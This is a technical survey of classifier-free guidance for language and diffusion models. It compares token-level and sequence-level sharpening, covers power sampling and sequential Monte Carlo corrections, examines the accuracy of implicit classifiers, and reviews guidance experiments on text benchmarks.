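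With a real model, guidance above 1 can improve quality by correcting for the implicit classifier's errors. Suppose half of the unguided texts are bad, and the classifier gives good texts a probability of 0.9 and bad ones 0.1, when the correct values are 1 and 0. Under the sequence-level distribution, 10% of the texts are bad at γ = 1 and only 0.14% at γ = 3. The exponent moves the distribution closer to the one that the hard labels in the training data would give. This works only where the classifier already gives good texts a higher probability than bad ones.

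The results of Frans and colleagues fit this account. They trained agents on recorded behaviour and labelled an action 1 if it was at least as good as the recorded policy's average in that situation, and 0 otherwise. They note that the ideal policy is then the same at every guidance strength, yet varying the strength improved performance in practice. Dhariwal and Nichol's image results also fit it. A clean picture of a dog leaves almost no doubt about its class, so the ideal distribution hardly depends on γ, yet their pictures also improved with guidance above the theoretically correct strength.

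Labels are soft when human raters disagree about a text. p(c|x) then lies between 0 and 1 even for a perfect model, and a higher γ shifts sampling toward texts that more of the raters would approve. A fixed scoring program always gives a text the same label, so guidance above 1 should help only to the extent that the model has learned the labels imperfectly. Recording each rater's vote separately would preserve the intermediate probabilities that a higher γ can sharpen.

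### The same problem in diffusion models

Diffusion models have the same mismatch between averages and powers, even though they have no next token. A noisy image could have come from many clean ones, so its implicit p(c|x) is an average of p(c|x) over those clean images. At each noise level, guidance raises that average to the power γ. Sampling from the intended distribution would require raising p(c|x) for each clean image to the power γ before averaging.

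Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, worked through a case simple enough to solve exactly. The data are single numbers. The label c comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and x equals c plus independent noise of variance 1. The unconditional variance of x is then 2, and the variance given c = 0 is 1. They compared two standard samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which follows a fixed path from the starting noise. Without guidance both produce the same distribution. With guidance, their formulas give these variances:

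| γ | Intended distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Both samplers narrow the output more than they should, and DDIM does so exponentially in γ. (The paper describes the DDPM variance at high γ as about twice the intended one, but its formulas give about half.) The calculation assumes perfect predictions and infinitely small steps, so the excess narrowing comes from the method itself.

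In another example, Bradley and Nakkiran used two well-separated clusters, one per label. A point's position then almost determines its label, so the intended distribution is nearly identical to the requested label's cluster at any γ of 1 or more. Guided samples still had a shifted mean with both samplers, and with DDIM their distribution also became lopsided.

Bradley and Nakkiran's main theorem shows that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, guided DDPM alternates between a denoising step toward the ordinary conditional distribution and a step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics is a random walk that drifts toward more probable images and would settle into its target distribution if it ran long enough. Here the target is the sharpened distribution of noisy images at the current noise level, with exponent 2γ − 1 instead of γ. Guided DDPM takes only one Langevin step before the noise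 level changes, so the walk never settles. The theorem doesn't give a formula for the distribution of finished images, which they leave open, and it doesn't cover DDIM.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved where samples go when γ is large. Their clearest case is again a hard label. Two equally common classes occupy separate intervals on either side of zero, so every point in the right-hand interval is certain to belong to its class. The intended distribution is therefore the same at every γ above 0. But as γ grows, the deterministic sampler puts more and more of its samples in a narrowing strip at the interval's outer edge, farthest from the other class. While samples are still noisy, those farther from the other class are more likely to have come from the right-hand class. Guidance pushes samples in that direction, even though this difference disappears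 in the clean data.

Chidambaram and colleagues also considered two overlapping normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, each with variance 1. Under strong guidance towards the right-hand class, nearly all samples lie beyond √(γ−1). The intended distribution moves outward far more slowly as γ grows. At γ = 101, it peaks near 2.5, while √(γ−1) is 10. These results assume perfect predictions. Another theorem shows that if the predictions contain any error, strong enough guidance can push samples outside the range of the data.

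The work of He and colleagues is the closest to language models, because it concerns discrete tokens. A masked diffusion model starts with every position hidden and reveals the tokens in random order. They assumed perfect predictions and solved the process exactly for texts of one and two tokens. With one token, guidance samples exactly the intended distribution. With two, each text's intended probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to

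1/Z(first token) + 1/Z(second token)

where Z is the normaliser for revealing the remaining token once the named one is known. A left-to-right model has only the first of these terms, so the formula extends the earlier result to two possible orders.

The order in which tokens are generated can matter a great deal. If S and R are each followed by a single distinct token, the formula of He and colleagues gives a mean quality of 0.91 at γ = 5, compared with 0.71 for left-to-right sampling and 0.95 for the sequence-level distribution. The masked model often reveals the second token first, and can then select the certainly good ending directly.

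He and colleagues found that hard labels don't prevent the distortion either. Suppose no complete text belongs to two classes, but some individual tokens occur in both. Guidance then favours texts made of tokens that are unique to the wanted class. At γ = 3, such a text gets a factor of 2, while a text whose tokens each leave the class probability at 50% gets a factor of 0.5, even though both texts certainly belong to the class. In a quality-labelled corpus, guidance would favour texts written in words that rarely appear in bad text over equally good texts written in common words.

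For continuous diffusion, *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reports that Jiang and Ma (2026) express the output of the deterministic guided sampler through a correction that accumulates along the denoising path. The product of normalisers has a similar role for tokens. Other parts of the diffusion theory don't transfer. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that explanations based on the denoising process don't apply directly to models that generate one token at a time. A language model has no Langevin steps, and its texts have no geometric outer edge.

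Guidance can still help when it doesn't sample from the intended distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two ways it can do so: by improving the output of an ideal guided sampler, or by narrowing the gap between that sampler and a trained one. They illustrate the gap with a small network that made accurate predictions only near the largest cluster of the data. Without guidance, its samples were wrong away from that cluster. At γ = 3, almost all samples stayed near the cluster, where the network was accurate, so the trained sampler came closer to the ideal one.

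### Power sampling and low temperature

The most direct studies of the difference between token-level and sequence-level sharpening use no label. The power distribution weights each whole text by p(x)^α, with α above 1, and normalises once. Low-temperature sampling instead raises each token's probability to the power α and normalises at every step. This sampling method is the same operation as guidance with a baseline that gives every token equal probability.

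*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows with a two-token example that sampling from the power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling. The published probabilities add up to 0.9. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 44% for "ab", 28% each for "ba" and "bb", and 0% for "aa". At α = 2, the power distribution starts with "a" 56% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely text. Low-temperature sampling starts with "a" only 39% of the time, because it favors "b" as the more likely first token without accounting for the split of its probability between two endings.

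Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to sample from the power distribution. The program writes a block of text, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It then divides the new version's probability to the power α by the old version's, and corrects this ratio for how likely the program was to propose each version. If the corrected ratio is above 1, the program accepts the new version. Otherwise it accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. After enough rounds the texts follow the power distribution, but nobody knows in advance how many rounds that takes.

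*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rewriting with sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps many partial texts at once. Each text grows one token at a time at low temperature and carries a weight that corrects for the normalisers. When a few texts have most of the weight, the program copies them and drops those with little weight. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) instead estimates the effect of future tokens by sampling short continuations. Azizi and colleagues compared the methods at α = 4 on the model Qwen2.5-7B. MATH500 contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school word problems.

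| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | Time relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 60.7% | 1.00 |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 77.0% | 1.24 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 84.5% | 28.30 |
| *Scalable Power Sampling* | 70.8% | 82.5% | 2.5–3.5 |
| *Power-SMC* | 71.5% | 84.8% | 1.61 |

Low temperature alone gives more than half of the improvement, and targeting the sequence-level distribution adds another 8 or 9 points on MATH500. The times are elapsed times and don't show the total amount of computation. Sequential Monte Carlo with N candidates needs N times as many predictions, but a graphics processor can make them in parallel. Metropolis–Hastings must finish each rewrite before starting the next, and Azizi and colleagues calculate that with ten rewrites per block it must take at least six times as long as ordinary sampling.

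The gain doesn't appear everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the Metropolis–Hastings method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The method solved 13.75% of the 30 problems from 2025, compared with 13.33% for always choosing the most likely token. On 90 older problems it did slightly worse, solving 10.00% against 11.11%. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Many language models give repetitive text a high probability, so a sampler that comes closer to the power distribution can also produce more of it. Sampling closer to a sequence-level target helps only if the target ranks texts well, and for guidance that ranking depends on the implicit classifier.

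### Correcting guided sampling

The simplest exact correction for guidance is rejection sampling. The program writes complete texts with ordinary conditional sampling and keeps each one with probability p(c|x)^(γ−1). With a perfect model, the kept texts follow the sequence-level distribution at strength γ. In the example with three endings, the program would keep 30% of texts at γ = 3. The computation needed per kept text rises quickly with γ. At γ = 5, the program keeps a typical text with p(c|x) = 0.5 only one time in 16, and it has to finish each text before rejecting it.

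Sequential Monte Carlo can discard weak candidates earlier. Azizi and colleagues tested it on the power distribution, not on guidance, but the same algebra applies. At each step, the program extends each candidate by one guided token and multiplies the candidate's weight by that step's normaliser, Z(h). This requires no additional predictions, because the program already computes the normaliser when it rescales the guided probabilities. Azizi and colleagues prove that sampling at low temperature is the best way to propose tokens for the power distribution without looking ahead, in the sense that the weight then doesn't depend on which token is drawn. By the same argument, the ordinary guided prediction is the best such proposal for guidance.

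At γ = 5, 71% of the candidates start with S and 29% with R. At the second token, the weights of the R candidates increase by a factor of 16 and those of the S candidates stay the same. The R candidates then account for 87% of the total weight, the same share as in the sequence-level distribution.

This correction only reweights the candidates already sampled, so it cannot recover the better text if none of them starts with R. At γ = 20, guidance starts with R 2.5% of the time, so there is a 66% chance that none of 16 candidates does. Azizi and colleagues reduce the equivalent problem in power sampling by starting with an exponent of 1 and raising it as the text grows, while adjusting the weights to keep the final target the same. With guidance, starting at γ = 1 would make 45% of the candidates begin with R. Sixteen candidates would still require 32 predictions per token, two for each candidate,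 compared with one for ordinary conditional sampling.

McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, avoid reweighting in the special case where data are strings of −1s and 1s and the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each position. For such rewards, shifting and rescaling the noisy input of a perfect denoiser gives exactly the prediction needed for the sharpened distribution, with no guidance term. A real network must be trained on randomly rescaled data to handle these unusual inputs. The quality of a text is rarely a sum of independent contributions from its parts, so the result doesn't directly provide an exact sampler for quality labels.

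## How accurate the implicit classifier is

The ratio of two language-model predictions classifies text well above chance in most tests. With plenty of labelled data, it usually does worse than a network trained to classify, and it is more sensitive to the exact wording. Almost all the evidence comes from systems closely related to a model trained on quality tokens: small steering models, text classifiers, reward models and translation systems.

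### GeDi

In *GeDi*, Krause and colleagues used a small model to steer GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the small model on positive and negative film reviews for sentiment, and on toxic and harmless online comments for detoxification.

They doubted that ordinary conditional training alone would make the smaller model a good enough classifier. This doubt is plausible because knowing the label barely lowers the training loss. If 42% of texts are good, the label can lower the loss on a whole text by at most 0.68 nats on average. A 200-token text with an average loss of 3 nats per token has a total loss of 600 nats. A model that ignored the control token completely would therefore do at most about 0.1% worse on its training objective, and a slight improvement in grammar would make up for it.

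*GeDi* therefore adds a second loss:

L = λ · L_text + (1 − λ) · L_label

L_text is the usual next-token loss with the code placed before the passage. L_label is the negative log of the correct code's probability, computed with Bayes' rule from the whole passage. At λ = 1 this is ordinary conditional training, and a lower λ emphasizes classification more. That makes next-token prediction worse, which matters less here because the large model generates the text.

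Krause and colleagues report that *GeDi* controlled sentiment more strongly than the best earlier method and generated text more than 30 times faster. They also report that it made GPT-2 significantly less toxic without lowering its linguistic quality. The detoxification test compared a classifier trained partly with a classification loss (λ = 0.6) to a purely generative one (λ = 1). Text steered by the first scored 1.17 for toxicity (lower is better) and 3.44 for linguistic quality (higher is better), while text steered by the second scored 1.13 and 3.25. The classification loss therefore did not reduce toxicity, and the purely generative classifier was already good enough to steer with. Toxic language may be an easy case, since a few words are often enough to identify it.

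### Generative and discriminative classifiers

A discriminative classifier reads a text and outputs a label. A generative classifier computes how probable the text is under each label and picks the label that makes it most probable. A model with control tokens classifies in this second way. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, compared the two methods on nine public data sets, including film reviews, news topics and hate speech. They trained transformers with 1, 6 and 12 layers from scratch in 2,835 runs, using from 128 labelled examples to the full data set.

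One of their designs, a left-to-right model with the label in front of the text, closely matches conditional training. They compared it with a discriminative encoder, which reads the whole text at once. With 12 layers and few examples, the label-first model classified better than the encoder. Its advantage shrank as the data grew, and the encoder did better on the full data sets. With one layer, both were close to guessing on small samples, and only the encoder improved with more data. Yogatama and colleagues had found the same small-sample advantage for generative classifiers in 2017, using older recurrent networks.

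An automatic scorer can label an entire pretraining corpus for quality, and the generative classifier did worse when data was plentiful. Labels from human raters are scarcer, so the comparison is more favourable to the generative classifier when they are used. But a model with billions of parameters and general pretraining is far outside the range of these experiments.

Kasa and colleagues also corrupted the test texts until each classifier's score fell 10% below its peak. The 12-layer encoder reached that point after random removal of 51.1% of tokens, compared with 37.8% for the label-first model. When random tokens replaced the originals, the thresholds were 32.2% for the encoder and 28.9% for the label-first model. A generative classifier has to assign a probability to every token, including the random ones, so noise directly affects its score.

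This study didn't test a change of subject or source, which is a different problem from random noise. It cites Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), who found that generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts (features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere) and are more robust to changes in the data.

### Log-ratios as judges of responses

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested a log-ratio directly against a conventional classifier built on the same network. Both judges learned from pairs of responses in which one was preferred. The conventional judge adds a linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of the response into a score. The other judge's score is proportional to

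log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained model and π_ref a copy from before training. This has the same form as the log-ratio for a control token, but the two predictions come from different versions of the model, and training acts on the ratio itself.

The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge scored the preferred response higher, averaged over six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Guessing would get 50%.

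| Trained on | Tested on | Linear layer | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The log-ratio did worse than the linear layer when the wording changed but the task stayed the same, and better when judges trained on chat scored maths and code.

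Razin and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in a smaller experiment. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both judges to prefer agreement. Both scored 100% on the original responses. On paraphrases, the linear layer still scored 100%, but the log-ratio scored about 2%, so it nearly always preferred the wrong response. According to their analysis of the training updates, this can happen because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that could fill the same position, including its synonyms. The linear layer avoids this because it works on the internal representation, which is similar for responses that mean the same thing.

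Conditional training should have less of this problem because it fits word frequencies in a large body of labelled text. A synonym that is common in good text therefore also gains probability after the "good" token. The 2% figure comes from training on eight fixed responses and is a poor guide to the size of the problem in a pretrained model. The mechanism still suggests that the ratio will be least reliable for wordings that are rare in the labelled data.

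In the same study, Razin and colleagues showed that a model can judge answers it can't write, so an inability to write them doesn't explain the log-ratio's weakness. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The log-ratio picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the linear layer, yet the model behind it couldn't generate a single correct route. An accurate implicit classifier therefore doesn't guarantee that guidance will find good text.

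### Translation models trained on quality tokens

The closest test of a model trained with quality tokens comes from translation, because human scores are available for comparison. In *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023) scored 295.8 million English–German sentence pairs with MetricX-QE, an automatic metric of translation quality. They split the scores into ten equal-sized groups and assigned each group a token. One model saw the token before translating, as in conditional training, while another had to predict it after finishing the translation.

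The table shows how the second model's predictions correlate with human scores on a public test set, for individual sentences and for the average quality of whole translation systems. BLEU is an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation.

| Judge | Sentences | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE | 0.626 | 0.969 |
| Predicted quality token | 0.412 | 0.932 |
| Probability of the translation | 0.213 | 0.722 |
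| BLEU | 0.192 | 0.916 |

Training on quality labels gave the model information about quality that its ordinary probabilities lacked, though it still had less than the judge that supplied the labels. The model's quality predictions also worked on its own translations, where the median MetricX-QE score rose steadily from the group with the lowest predicted quality to the group with the highest. The model was particularly good at identifying bad translations.

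It was much worse at choosing the best translation. Tomani and colleagues generated 1,024 translations of each sentence and kept the one with the best predicted quality. Human evaluators found an average of 2.07 errors per translation, compared with 1.81 for an ordinary model, though Tomani and colleagues didn't mark the difference as statistically significant. Automatic metrics improved, however. COMET, which wasn't used for labelling, rose from 85.8 to 86.5. Selecting with the full MetricX-QE model reduced the average to 1.50 errors. The model with the quality token in front had the fewest errors, averaging 1.43 with a single translation and no selection.

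Neither model provides a measurement of the implicit classifier, because the second predicts the label directly and Tomani and colleagues never compared the first model's predictions under different tokens. No study appears to have measured the implicit classifier of a model trained on quality tokens while guidance was steering that model. Such a study would involve generating text at several values of γ, recording the quality implied by the ratios, and having independent raters label the text. Measuring accuracy on ordinary text is not a substitute, because guidance favours texts that the classifier scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

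### Where the errors come from

#### Small differences between large numbers

In the 200-token example, the classifier has to estimate a difference of less than 1 between two totals of about 600. If one prediction is off by 0.01 per token and the other isn't, the error adds up to 2, enough to turn even odds that the text is good into an 88% chance. Errors that both predictions share cancel out, which is a reason to run one network twice rather than subtract the outputs of two separately trained networks.

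However, Razin and colleagues also trained log-probability judges without the reference model, and the gap to the linear layer remained, so subtraction wasn't the main problem. When a sampler picks a token, it uses only that token's ratio, so accumulated error harms verdicts on whole texts more than it harms any single step of guidance.

#### Verdicts on unfinished text

The accuracy figures above are all for complete texts, but guidance needs a classification at every token. Krause and colleagues point out that a fragment can already be toxic, while nobody can call a text non-toxic until it is finished. Their classification loss doesn't address this asymmetry, because it scores complete passages.

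Some of the uncertainty about a fragment comes from the rest of the text still being open, not from error. In *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025), a translation study, a judge that scores a translation token by token correlated twice as well with human ratings as the translation model's own log-probabilities did. Judges that gave one score to the complete translation did better still.

#### Labels that follow surface features

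A classifier can predict the label perfectly and still measure quality poorly. Suppose good texts average 1,000 tokens and bad ones 200, with a constant chance of stopping at each token within each group. Length alone then raises the odds that a 1,000-token text is good by a factor of 11, and cuts the odds for a 200-token text by more than half. The ratio for the end-of-text token would count against a short but complete answer. Similarly, if raters approve of formal prose, "therefore" gets a ratio above 1 even in a bad argument.

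More training doesn't remove this error, because the classifier predicts the labels correctly. Only better labels help, such as labels made by comparing texts of similar length and style.

### Ranking and calibration

A classifier ranks well if it usually gives a better text a higher probability than a worse one. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often texts are good, so that 70% of the texts it rates at 70% are good. A classifier can have one property without the other. For example, squaring a calibrated classifier's probabilities leaves its ranking unchanged but makes it miscalibrated.

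The percentages from Razin and colleagues measure only ranking. Kasa and colleagues also measured calibration, by comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. On film reviews with five levels of sentiment, the encoder was well calibrated at every training size. Larger models were calibrated no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, even where they classified more accurately.

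How much each property matters to guidance depends on γ. At γ = 1, only the conditional prediction matters. Slightly above 1, both quality and ordinary probability affect what is sampled, and the size of each ratio determines how much quality counts. At very high γ, the option with the highest ratio gets nearly all the probability, so the result depends on whether the classifier ranks the right option first.

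The example with three endings shows the difference. A, B and C again make up 60%, 30% and 10% of unguided texts. The last two columns give the true average chance that the sampled text is good.

| Classifier | Values for A, B and C | γ = 1.5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Right order, wrong sizes | 0.09, 0.25, 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B wrongly above C | 0.3, 0.9, 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

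The second classifier squares the correct probabilities, so a γ of 1.5 acts like a γ of 3. Ending C then appears 58% of the time instead of 29%. The average text is better, but the sampler has moved further from the unconditional model than the user intended. Choosing a lower γ corrects this completely, but it wouldn't if the classifier were overconfident about only some subjects, because no single γ would suit them all. At γ = 10 the miscalibration hardly matters.

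The third classifier's one small ranking mistake has little effect at γ = 1.5, but at γ = 10 the sampler chooses B 84% of the time and loses most of the benefit of guidance. A good average ranking is therefore not enough at high γ, which is consistent with the translation model's poor first choices out of 1,024.

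## Experiments with text models

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi ran the most direct test of guidance on trained labels in text in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025). They trained language models on web pages, labelling all but a tenth of them, and applied classifier-free guidance when sampling. Most other text experiments compare the model's predictions under a prompt with its predictions when the prompt is missing or altered. This needs no special training but gives a less well-defined baseline.

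### A test with trained labels

The models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Each page had a metadata field in front of it, enclosed by two special markers. Fan and colleagues trained separate models with different contents in the field:

- The web address of the page.
- A quality score from 0 to 5. The score came from a classifier trained on 450,000 pages that the language model Llama 3 had rated for educational value.
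- A topic and a format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". With 24 topics and 24 formats, there are 576 combinations.

The field was empty in 10% of documents, spread evenly through training, so the models learned to predict text unconditionally. Because the training loss excluded the metadata, these models, unlike those of Korbak and colleagues, never learned to predict the label. The only way to judge quality with them is to compare their predictions with and without the label.

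Only the web addresses made training faster. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score that an ordinary model reached on nine benchmarks after 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels did not noticeably change the training loss, which fits the earlier estimate that a quality label can lower it only slightly. At γ = 1, putting "Quality Score: 5" before the benchmark questions raised the average of the model trained with quality scores from 46.6% to 47.0%. The ordinary model got 46.7% without any label.

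To test guidance, Fan and colleagues collected 50 prompts about health and 50 about history. The models continued each prompt for 64 tokens in three ways: with an empty field (γ = 0), with the label (γ = 1) and with guidance at γ = 1.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each continuation from 1 to 10 based on its coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. Fan and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds. They also tested a model trained without metadata, for which the label was just extra text before the prompt.

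| Subject and label | Trained, γ = 0 | Trained, γ = 1 | Trained, γ = 1.5 | Ordinary, γ = 0 | Ordinary, γ = 1 | Ordinary, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, quality score 5 | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.37 | 8.22 | 8.09 |
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |
| Health, web address | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 | 7.98 | 7.79 | 8.12 |
| History, quality score 5 | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 | 5.52 | 5.68 | 7.04 |
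| History, topic and format | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 |
| History, web address | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 | 4.88 | 5.60 | 6.45 |

Guidance improved the trained models in all six rows, by an average of 0.92 points over ordinary conditional sampling. The ordinary model gained 0.40 points on average and got slightly worse in two rows. Fan and colleagues conclude that training on metadata makes a model easier to steer.

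#### Quality scores

For the quality label, that conclusion has little support. The model trained on quality scores did better than the ordinary model on health but worse on history. Guided text from each model averaged 7.57 across the two subjects. Training on the scores therefore gave no measurable advantage over writing "Quality Score: 5" in front of the prompt.

Part of the explanation is noise. At γ = 0 the ordinary model gets no label, so its three scores for each subject should differ only by chance. They range from 7.75 to 8.37 on health and from 4.88 to 5.52 on history, so chance alone can produce a difference of 0.6. The quality-trained model's gain on health (0.49) and the ordinary model's lead on history (0.59) are both smaller than that.

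The ordinary model's increase from 5.68 to 7.04 on history is harder to explain as noise. Web text contains many ratings, so the model may have learned a connection between high scores and careful writing. But the same label lowered its score on health, which shouldn't happen if that connection were general.

These particular scores could also be expected to have a weak effect. They measure educational value, while the judge rated accuracy and coherence. FineWeb-Edu had already excluded most poor pages, so the model had little bad text to contrast with the good. And a score for a whole page carries very little information per token, as the earlier comparison of sentence and document labels showed.

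#### Topic and format

Topic and format labels gave the largest gains, and training clearly mattered for them. Guided text from the trained model averaged 8.11 across the two subjects, compared with 6.85 from the ordinary model. On history, guidance raised the trained model's score by 1.92 points, about three times the noise.

One likely reason is that such a label provides much more information about a text. If all 576 combinations were equally common, the product of the ratios over a text could reach 576. For a quality label that a fifth of pages carry, the limit is 5. The advantage is smaller in this test than those numbers suggest, because a prompt about health already indicates the topic. Much of the benefit may come from the format, since "Knowledge Article" favours text that presents facts in an orderly way.

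In one example from the paper, the prompt was "Common causes of balance problems in older people include". Without a label, the model listed poor nutrition, ageing and underlying conditions, and the judge rated the answer 5.5. With the label, it listed medications and ear problems, then drifted into physical therapy, and scored 7.0. With guidance, it listed changes in the inner ear, Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis, stroke and vitamin B12 deficiency, and scored 9.0.

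Guidance on a label favors text that is typical of the label's category, whether or not the text is true. When Fan and colleagues used the address of a medical news site to guide completions of the prompt "Paris is known for", the model generated text crediting Paris with the discovery of insulin and the X-ray. Insulin was discovered in Toronto and the X-ray in Würzburg.

#### How much of the gain comes from the label

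In the trained models, adding the label at γ = 1 improved the score by only 0.08 points on average. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 added another 0.92 points, although this step moves the logits only half as far as the first. If the implicit classifier fully explained the improvement, the first step should have helped more.

Guidance may also help by concentrating probability on fewer tokens. Small models often produce more accurate text when sampling favors likely words, whatever the label. Sampling with the label at a lower temperature would show how much this matters, but Fan and colleagues don't report this comparison.

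They chose γ = 1.5 by trying a range of values and plotting the judge's ratings against γ. They don't mention using separate prompts for this search. If they used the same prompts as in the final test, the guided scores are somewhat inflated, because γ = 1.5 was the best of several settings while the other two methods had nothing to tune. The best value also depends on the label and prompt. At γ = 2, a label that doesn't fit the prompt can produce absurd text, as in their samples about Julius Caesar.

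The test also covers only one model size and one data set, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, and 64 tokens are too few to show whether guided text becomes repetitive or incoherent. The judge was also told to rate medical accuracy using only the information in the prompt and the continuation.

Fan and colleagues could have avoided using a judge by testing on a benchmark with known answers. They decided against this because they considered guided probabilities no longer trustworthy. But a multiple-choice benchmark only requires the model to rank the answers, and it can do that with guided probabilities even if they are badly calibrated. Sanchez and colleagues had already scored guided models this way in 2023.

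### Other models with trained tokens

Fan and colleagues note that the earlier guidance methods they discuss for language models all used models pretrained without metadata. There are still few published tests of guidance on trained quality, safety or reward tokens. Several recent projects train suitable tokens but describe other uses for them.

In *Safety Pretraining*, the model learns to predict the warning token that marks unsafe passages, so a high probability for this token is a sign that the text is becoming unsafe. Safe Beam Search generates several continuations at once and avoids those in which the warning token is likely. This method gets the label's probability directly from one prediction, whereas guidance infers it from the ratio of two predictions.

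*MOSAIC* (2026) adds safety tokens to a finished language model. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and learns fewer than ten vectors for each category of safety rule. A user turns a rule on by inserting its vectors and off by removing them. Without the vectors, the model makes exactly the same predictions as it did before they were learned, so those predictions would be a natural baseline for guidance.

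*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model with 11 billion active parameters, describes a metadata field much like that of Fan and colleagues. The field gives the content type, language, domain and source of each training text to make training more efficient. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both the field and the text, and after that only the text. Because every training example has a field, the model would have no training on unlabelled text to provide a baseline for guidance.

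### Prompts in place of trained tokens

Sanchez and colleagues needed no labels because they treated the prompt as the condition. Their 2023 experiments remain the broadest test of guidance in text, although the models are now old. The researchers compared γ = 1.5 with ordinary sampling on 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. They computed the baseline prediction from only the last token of the prompt.

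The table shows how many of the 15 models improved on each benchmark, along with the accuracy of the smallest and largest LLaMA models, which have 7 and 65 billion parameters. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy first without guidance, then with it.

| Benchmark | Task | Better | Worse | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 15 | 0 | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
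| SciQ | Science questions | 15 | 0 | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
| ARC, easy | School science | 15 | 0 | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible endings | 15 | 0 | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 14 | 0 | 77.4 → 79.8 | 82.3 → 82.6 |
| ARC, challenge | Harder school science | 11 | 4 | 41.5 → 43.9 | 55.6 → 59.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a passage | 10 | 4 | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
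| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 6 | 7 | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande | Which noun fits a gap | 0 | 15 | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

The result on LAMBADA attracted the most attention. With guidance, LLaMA-7B beat the 77.9% that the 540-billion-parameter PaLM had scored without it. The benchmark suits guidance because the last word of each passage is easy to guess from the whole passage but hard to guess from the final sentence alone. A baseline that sees only one token favours words that would fit almost anywhere, and guidance lowers the probability of those words.

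A lower temperature couldn't have produced this gain, because LAMBADA checks only which word the model considers most likely.

The losses are more widespread than the paper's summary suggests. Sanchez and colleagues name ARC challenge and WinoGrande as the exceptions and say they don't know why. But all four LLaMA models also got worse on BoolQ and TriviaQA, and the three largest Pythia models got worse on TriviaQA.

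Guidance is likely to lower accuracy in some cases. If a model's probabilities correctly reflected which answer is right, choosing the most probable answer at γ = 1 would give the highest accuracy. Guidance can improve on that only if the model's probabilities depend too little on the prompt. Otherwise, it discards useful information by lowering the scores of answers that are common in general. If a model has only partly learned the answer to a trivia question, a common answer may be a good choice because it is common.

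#### Code and reasoning

Sanchez and colleagues also tested code generation on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. The table shows their results for CodeGen-350M, a small model for Python, at a temperature of 0.2.

| γ | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
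| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

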